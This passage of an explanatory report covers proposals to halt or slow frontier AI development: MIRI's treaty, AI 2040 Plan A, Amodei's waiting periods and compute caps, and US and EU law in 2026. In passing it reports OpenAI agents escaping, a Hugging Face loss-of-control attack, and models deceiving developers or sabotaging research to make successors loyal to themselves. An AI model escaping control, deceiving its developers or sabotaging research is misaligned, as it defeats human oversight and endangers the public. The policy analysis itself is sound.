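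However, these inspections need the unanimous approval of an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The draft would therefore let either country veto an inspection of itself or block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The other country might treat a veto as an admission of guilt, but it would have to act on suspicion. This veto power looks like a mistake, and negotiators could fix it by denying a vote to the country under suspicion.

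A fairly small secret project could exceed the agreement's training limit and eventually build a highly capable model. A thousand H100s would have cost about $31 million in 2025, which almost any government can afford. They would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and in a year they could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one-sixteenth the size of Grok 4's. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run of that size could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 after about two and a half years. The team thinks smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the chips for many such projects may already be missing from official records.

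A project needs skilled researchers as well as chips, and Barnett argues that other countries might notice if top researchers disappeared from public life. Some researchers who joined might be frightened enough to report the project. These checks would work best against large projects and worst against a few loyal experts at a military base.

If one member suspected another of breaking the agreement, it would first ask for an explanation, which the other would have to provide within five days. The council could then order extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. The draft allows a country, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment behind a superintelligence project, even in a country that never signed. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

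A promise like that might not hold after an actual attack, especially one on a nuclear power. A threat to bomb a small country is much more believable than a threat to bomb the United States or China. In practice, the treaty would last only as long as both governments wanted it to.

### Countries that stay out, and what arms control suggests

The team estimates that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps two years. MIRI answers that if the treaty covered the United States, China and their close allies, countries outside it could not make state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips they already owned would wear out. Members would refuse to sell these countries more chips, try to stop their own researchers from moving there, and offer access to their computing power as a reason to join. MIRI accepts that a pause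 covering only some countries could not remove the danger completely.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that seek dangerous technology, but neither example is very encouraging. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured severe sanctions and built its bomb anyway. The United States and Israel resorted to sabotage against Iran and, in June 2025, to air strikes.

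The draft borrows from many older agreements, with mixed records:

| Agreement | What the draft takes from it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | A limit below what countries already have | The naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Starting with what inspectors can detect | It left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect |
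| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Inspection of civilian industry | 191 countries joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea left |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Permanent monitoring at factories | The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia abandoned it in 2025 |
| START I, 1991 | Exchanges of data and visits to sensitive sites | Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and each side had to give up over 4,000 warheads |
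| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Short-notice inspections | Members declared 97 production sites and verifiably destroyed most of them |

START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, is the most hopeful precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Past arms treaties did well at counting large objects such as ships, missiles and factories. Inspectors could count AI data centres in the same way, but not algorithms. A ban on AI research would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated for years.

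The draft treaty would also have to work much more reliably than any of these agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still useful although four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside it. But if MIRI is right that a single misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, an AI treaty that failed once would have failed completely. A treaty that only delayed that failure by ten years could still be worth having, though it would not provide lasting safety.

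### When could development resume?

The draft treaty includes a procedure for resuming development, something critics often say a halt lacks. A technical body would test new models and could raise or lower the limits, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. In an emergency, its director could change the limits alone for up to 30 days. Larger changes would need both countries' agreement, and all members would review the treaty every three years.

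The proposal sets no exact standard for when to end the halt. The team suggests waiting until alignment research has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. The team also wants strong protection against misuse and a single cautious project that the whole world can monitor. It leaves the details to later negotiators and expects the wait could last decades. Because either country could veto ending the halt, the more cautious one would effectively decide. This should reassure anyone who fears the halt would end too early, but a government could also use its veto for reasons unrelated to safety, such as hurting the other's economy.

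A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. A superpower that wanted to leave seems unlikely to obey these rules, and the team admits that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. It suggests, among other things, that both countries install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently shut them down.

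### Is there time to negotiate?

The team wrote in 2025 that the political will for its treaty did not exist. MIRI replies that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or near miss could change governments' minds quickly. It doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. The two countries might first promise not to use AI to attack power grids and hospitals. They could then set up hotlines, tell each other about large training runs and test inspection methods together, before later agreeing to binding limits.

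Diplomats often work this way, but it takes a long time. The START I talks ran on and off for nine years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a fixed compute limit proposed at the start of talks that long would be nearly 20,000 times weaker by the time it was signed.

Barnett therefore wants governments to take some more modest steps now so that they could still impose a halt later. They would record where AI chips are, keep chip-making equipment in a few countries, pay for research on monitoring, and require companies to report what their models can do. He says governments could overcome some obstacles later, such as a country's refusal to allow inspections, but could not undo the discovery of better algorithms. He warns that there may be no clear sign when it becomes too late for a halt.

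### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published another proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Like *AI 2027*, it is a detailed story, but the group presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

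*Executive summary*, a reader's account of the plan, lists the main steps:

1. Each country declares its computing power.
2. The whole world stops new training runs, probably while inspectors check that chips are only running existing models.
3. Governments negotiate for a long time.
4. Training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

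Plan A's first two steps are close to MIRI's treaty, but the last is almost the opposite. MIRI wants governments to stop research on better algorithms, while Plan A allows it and makes the results public. This avoids much of the censorship that MIRI's treaty would need, and it could make safety easier to study. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the benefit as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". But anyone with hidden chips would also get the improvements, so Plan A depends even more than MIRI's treaty on finding those chips.

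Like MIRI, the AI Futures Project worries that a country might suddenly leave the deal. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which resembles Carlsmith's suggestion of data centres that rivals could easily attack. For example, China would put some of its data centres in Canada and the United States some in Mongolia. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical newsletter essay, argues that this could make a crisis worse. Countries can hide nuclear missiles so that some survive a first strike, but everyone would know where these data centres were. In a false alarm, each side might rush to seize or destroy them first. The essay also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their interests. Both objections seem fair, and the first applies to MIRI's shutdown switches too.

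Plan A would still allow very rapid change. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This makes the plan more attractive to governments that want growth, but they would have to run a very complicated treaty during an economic upheaval.

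*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a 95 percent chance of a "great future" if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, including its hardest parts. The post is much less confident about a crude slowdown that caps computing power with no exception for safety research, which could use up political support and create an overhang. According to the post, such a slowdown would probably be better than nothing, but doing a slowdown well matters more than whether there is one. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven ways the plan could go wrong, including the collapse of the first treaty and inspection methods that prove harder to develop than expected.

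The two groups agree more than their plans suggest. Lifland calls MIRI's treaty "Plan S" and would accept either deal as the result of negotiations. They disagree mainly about what should happen after the initial pause. MIRI's longer halt is safer if alignment needs several decades, but if it needs about ten years of careful work with steadily better models, Plan A would solve it sooner and with less control over what people may study.

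### Plan B

If talks fail, Lifland's fallback, which the project calls Plan B, is for the United States to resume development as slowly as it safely can without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. This needs no treaty, but it would gain only as much time as the American lead plus any delay the United States imposed on China, far less than the many years Lifland wants.

Plan B could also make a later agreement harder to reach, because China would have good reason to see efforts to hold it back as hostile. Knowing when to give up on the talks is also hard, because the United States would use up its lead if it alone paused while the talks continued.

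## What would slowing down without stopping achieve?

A treaty could take years to negotiate, but a company or a single government could start slowing AI development much sooner. In autumn 2026, several people proposed ways to do this. The AI Futures Project estimates that the steps Anthropic has taken by itself would delay dangerous capabilities by weeks, and that a strict American limit on AI research could delay them by about a year.

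The word "pacing" covers all these ideas, and Leicht complains that nobody knows what it means in practice. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. In September, he wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's September plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

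1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, roughly the access its employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and helps assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
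3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them. The United States would negotiate with China but keep its export controls.

The first step supports the other two, because companies have little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

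In November, Amodei outlined an American law based on five principles:

| Principle | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company must admit them |
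| A speed limit on self-improvement | A much more capable model may not help improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides so |
| Pacing the frontier | Models that reach certain capability thresholds do not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security |

The government could also block a model's training, release or use inside the company if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants officials to follow a set procedure so that they cannot make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

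Some of these proposals dated from June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported then that Amodei wanted the government to have blocking powers, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, proposed that frontier developers hire at least one independent evaluator. By November, Amodei also wanted evaluators to work inside the companies and a limit on how quickly one model could help build the next.

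### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. The pre-training delay is from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

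Anthropic wanted the six-week delay mainly to protect its model weights and improve the next model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors might not welcome such a delay, and Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading. But all these measures are voluntary, so the company could drop them if a rival pulled ahead.

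OpenAI also supports pacing, but Altman was less specific in September. He said that he would admit outside evaluators and that safety checks would slow progress. If that is all pacing means, development will speed up again as companies learn to do the checks faster. A 60-day waiting period would not get shorter in this way. OpenAI has paused training twice, both times after its agents escaped, whereas Anthropic presents its own delay as a precaution.

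Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, thinks people will quickly lose control of AI on the present path. According to Mowshowitz, Barak's alternative would require a cap on the rate of progress, but Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

### How a waiting period works

A waiting period slows the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Under a 60-day rule, a company that finished a model on 1 March could test and sell it straight away, but until 30 April its own researchers would have to use an older model to write training code and run experiments.

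The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a similar rule in August, with a wait of perhaps nine months. In November, Westover suggested six. The August proposal gives two reasons to like such a rule besides the delay:

- The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it to speed up their work, so society would have more time to react.
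- It would take longer before any model doing AI research was capable enough to sabotage that research, or to make its successor loyal to itself.

A waiting period has more effect the more AI speeds up research, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast can accept the rule without expecting to lose much. Enforcing it would be harder, because auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research and whether to exempt safety research. Companies could use such an exemption as a loophole.

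### How a limit on research computing power works

A company with a new idea for an algorithm usually has to test it on many chips. A government could therefore slow research by limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate this with an imaginary company:

| Use of computing power | Before the limit | After the limit |
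|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data the company trains on | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would record every job on its chips, including who ran it and what data it used. It would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, publish the totals, and have an independent auditor check them. Customers would get far more computing power, so the company could keep earning money from its existing models.

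Separating safety research from capabilities research is difficult because so much work improves both. Larsen and Dean would count all such work as capabilities research, which would prevent companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research but also restrict some useful safety work. The August proposal would instead require companies to spend, for example, 25 percent of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. A company that secretly used that share for capabilities research would pay for all of it and have to give the results to its competitors.

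Companies might also cheat by using chips that do not appear in their records. On their website, Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company that reports using 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

A percentage limit also becomes looser as a company buys more chips. Cutting capabilities research from 66 to 15 percent of computing power would shrink it to less than a quarter of its former size. If the company's total computing power then tripled each year, capabilities research would return to its old size in about 16 months. Westover instead suggests limiting capabilities research to a fixed amount, 10 percent of what companies were spending on computing power at the end of 2026.

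Safety research can also get more computing power without slowing capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to compare taking chips from capabilities research with taking them from customers. In one example, development at full speed brings a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51 percent without changing when new capabilities arrive. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

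Gan's model challenges the view that delay matters more than what companies do with their chips, but it assumes that more computing power for safety research produces useful knowledge. If safety research mainly lacks good ideas, or time to test them, slowing capabilities would help more than the model implies.

### How delays to training and blocking powers work

Delaying a training run is the simplest measure, because a company only has to start later. Nobody has to agree on a definition of capabilities research, and an embedded evaluator could easily see whether a huge training run had begun.

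The government would use the power to block a model case by case. A company would assess the risks before training, evaluators would check its work, and the government would decide whether the company could go ahead. Lifland supports giving the government this power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. However, a hostile official could use it to punish one company and favour another. A limit on research computing power would be harder to abuse this way, since the same percentage would apply to every company.

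### How much time would these measures gain?

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from each measure except blocking powers, whose effect would depend on what the government decided to block:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
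| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| A 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself |

The first three estimates come from a simulation described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It has three stages. The first extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to predict when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. The second predicts how long AI will then take to match the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them. The third predicts how fast AI will improve itself once it no longer needs human researchers. The group runs the simulation many times with different assumptions, and the delay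 figures are medians from a wide range of results.

Only some of the assumptions rest on data, and the group calls the rest "intuitive guesses". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one assumption, about whether progress on long tasks speeds up by itself, can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The estimated delays are probably less sensitive to the assumptions than the dates are, because a mistake that made AI arrive too late in the simulation would do so with or without a waiting period. But a mistake about how much AI speeds up research would directly affect the estimated delay, and in November the group found that its model had badly underestimated this speedup.

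Lifland also made an assumption that favors the 60- to 90-day wait. In the simulation, the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, but Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Companies might then improve their models in many small steps, and regulators would have to decide when the steps added up to a new model.

### Why the estimates differ so much

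A simple example shows what a waiting period costs a company. Suppose its old model lets it do research twice as fast as people could by themselves, and its new model would let it work four times as fast. During a two-month wait, it does four months' worth of human research instead of eight. When the wait ends, it needs one month to do the missing work, so the rule has delayed it by a month:

delay per model = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

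If the new model worked ten times as fast as the old one, the delay would be 1.8 months. Each new model brings another wait, so the delays add up. This helps explain why Lifland expects a longer delay to the automation of white-collar work, which comes later. By then the company will have gone through more waits, and each new model may be a much bigger improvement on the last.

The late training run slows the company's progress much less because its other research continues. The delay also happens only once, whereas the estimate for the 14-day wait assumes the company applies it to every model. The delay can still serve its main purpose, which was to give Anthropic time for security and alignment.

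A cap on computing power has a large effect because it slows all research that needs experiments. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, think a cap is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would prefer both, because the cap works immediately and the waiting period helps more in the long term.

By these estimates, a 60- to 90-day wait gives at most five months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. An agency could extend the wait, and blocking dangerous models might add more time, but both would depend on officials acting when companies wanted to go ahead.

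### Is that enough without China?

Lifland's main complaint is that Amodei says little about international coordination. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small", but Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States could manage alone before China caught up.

In August, the AI Futures Project put the American lead at 4 to 8 months. It estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, so a purely American slowdown could gain about a year at most. The group also gave an example in which going at full speed brings a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and careful pacing that still keeps the United States ahead of China reduces this to around 40 percent. That would be a large improvement, but few people would call a 40 percent risk acceptable.

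In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is more optimistic about the lead, arguing that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, more chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments, so the United States could slow down for a while and still speed up again faster than China. This argument depends on export controls continuing to work. It also addresses only whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead, not whether the time gained would be enough to make AI safe.

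Slowing down might even lengthen America's lead over China, if companies used the time to improve their security before building a superhuman model. The AI Futures Project says American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built one.

### Who should set the pace?

Amodei believes Anthropic can improve the industry by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join the company because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

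Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low. If he is right, a rival that copied them would still be building superintelligence unsafely, and competition from Anthropic would have sped it up. He also complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that careful work can make the risk acceptable. He agrees with Amodei that states should be free to regulate frontier AI and that companies should remain liable for harm.

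Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing essays by technology executives, does not think these executives should set the pace of AI development. In September, Karpf (2026) accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was sincere, but argued that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market listing.

Karpf's best argument is about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such power. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less than the people they work beside, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. Karpf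 compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

Karpf overstates the case when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and in November he proposed letting them block models. To make evaluators independent as well as compulsory, a law would also have to say who chooses them, who pays them, and what they may publish. Rules on publication matter because Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

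### Can companies legally agree to slow down?

Antitrust law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, because that usually raises prices. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release better models less often, a court might treat them as a cartel even if they did it for safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

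*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree on release dates could also use their meetings to protect profits or keep out smaller rivals. A narrower exemption could cover only talks about safety standards and incidents.

A law that made every frontier company wait 60 days would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. A company could also slow down on its own, as Anthropic has. Antitrust law therefore matters most for agreements companies might want to make before Congress acts.

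### Amodei's case against a halt

Amodei argues against stopping altogether because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are very large, and that people can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

His first reason is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against the halt MIRI wants, which China would join and inspectors could verify. His second reason is strongest against a halt lasting decades, since a shorter one would only postpone the benefits. Both reasons also apply to pacing, though less strongly.

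The third reason is the most important. A halt would lead to deaths and add little safety if a year or two of careful work is enough to make AI safe, but pacing alone would only postpone the danger if alignment needs much longer. Larsen and Dean do not expect the year gained by their cap to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to negotiate a longer slowdown or a halt.

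## What have governments and the public made of these proposals?

As of early December 2026, no government has ordered its own frontier developers to slow down. Laws in California and the European Union require companies to disclose some of their safety practices, and two more American states will follow in January. Stronger measures exist only as voluntary promises, bills or proposals in speeches.

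### What the law requires

California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. New York's law is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois adds yearly independent audits, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

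The EU's AI Act covers more models, because its strictest rules for general-purpose AI start at 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Can officials stop a training run? | Can they block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No | No |
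| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | No | No |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | No | Yes, within the EU |

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

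In California, a company's promise to stop can become binding, because the state can fine a developer that breaks its published framework. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning that much about every five minutes. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. So the law gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, though it cited competition as the reason.

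European regulators have more power, since they can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and make it withdraw a model from the European market. But the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on sale. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally to build the next one, and regulators would have no model on the market to withdraw.

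The Hugging Face attack showed how easily an incident can fall outside these rules. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which also mentions recent doubts about whether American state laws can handle such events.

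### The White House accord

The American government's main response to the summer's incidents was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
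2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The third layer resembles the outside evaluation that Amodei wants, but the accord doesn't limit the speed of development, gives the government no power to block a model and creates no new legal duties. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does say that laws might eventually make sense.

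The signatories disagreed about what they had committed to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility". Mark Zuckerberg, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, could sign without changing his position.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This could confuse the debate about a ban. Campaigners use "superintelligence" for something nobody has built yet, but people used to the official term might think the campaigners want to ban every chatbot.

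### Why opponents reject new rules

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president praised this approach at the signing. The administration also objects to international rules. Common Dreams reported that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control".

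Sacks, who dared the companies to slow down alone, argued that they needed neither an antitrust exemption nor a new approval process, because the market already deals with the problem. In a post quoted in *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, he said that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably and that a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits. In his view, this gives OpenAI and Anthropic good commercial reasons to trade some of their models' power for reliability.

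Sacks was right that a company can slow down alone, as Anthropic showed in November. His argument about lawsuits works for harms that a company can pay for, but not for the worst ones, because the damages could exceed the company's assets and human extinction would leave nobody to sue.

The Free Beacon's editors add that global pacing would give up the American lead over China. They compare Amodei to Robert Oppenheimer, who helped build the atomic bomb and then asked President Truman to put atomic energy under international control. Truman privately called him a "crybaby scientist". But the comparison leaves out that Truman's government proposed international control at the United Nations in 1946, and that the Soviet Union refused.

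### Could Congress cancel the state laws?

Some opponents also want Congress to override the states' AI laws (preemption). The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI rules in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has fought every federal attempt since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives the group's position in its title. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state's statute, but only a legislature or a court can repeal or override it.

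The White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a compromise that would override state laws for three years. One safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

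Companies can fairly complain about having to follow several slightly different state laws. But those laws are the main binding American rules written for frontier developers. If Congress overrode them without a replacement, the country would be left with little more than the accord.

### Sanders's bill

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, and Bullis (2026) highlights five in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The strictest bills come from Senator Bernie Sanders. His first, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The Senate sent it to a committee in March.

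In August Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg. He quoted OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if a model reached a "critical" threshold without strong safeguards, and said "that moment is here". He warned that senators would act if the companies did not. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) describes the letter as a way to raise the pressure before the November elections.

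Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists its main provisions:

- Nobody may ever develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Advanced AI development stops until a new federal agency is running and has set safety rules.
- People who break the law face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face a "corporate death penalty".
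- The United States seeks international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

Sanders's ban is permanent, so in one way it is stricter than MIRI's treaty or the 2025 superintelligence statement, both of which include a way to lift the ban.

The bill's definition of superintelligence could make it stricter still. Bernie Sanders's Senate office writes in its official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the ban covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A regulator could argue that today's best models already qualify, since they write professional software and solve famous mathematical problems. Companies might then have to delete products that millions of people use, because the new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.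 The press release describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", which would be a much higher bar. Congress would have to settle the definition to make clear which systems the bill covers.

Several employees of frontier companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, said that the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

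### Speeches at the United Nations

World leaders discussed the danger at the UN General Assembly in the week of 21 September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the president of the Future of Life Institute, summarises the week. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

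None of this obliges any company to do anything. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on recursive self-improvement. Countries without frontier companies could still adopt his proposal to shut unsafe developers out of their markets. The EU can already bar individual models from its market.

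The table compares what advocates want with the closest thing that exists.

| What advocates want | Closest thing in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety rules and incident reports | State laws and the EU AI Act | Binding |
| Independent checks inside companies | Illinois's audits; the White House accord | Binding in Illinois from 2028; the accord is voluntary |
| Power to block a dangerous model | The EU's power to remove a model from its market | Binding, but only in the EU and not during training |
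| A waiting period before a model helps build its successor | Anthropic's 14-day experiment | Voluntary |
| A ban on superintelligence | Sanders's bill; Alex Sobel's bill in Britain | Proposed |
| An international slowdown or halt | Speeches and a declaration at the UN | Speech only |

### What the public thinks

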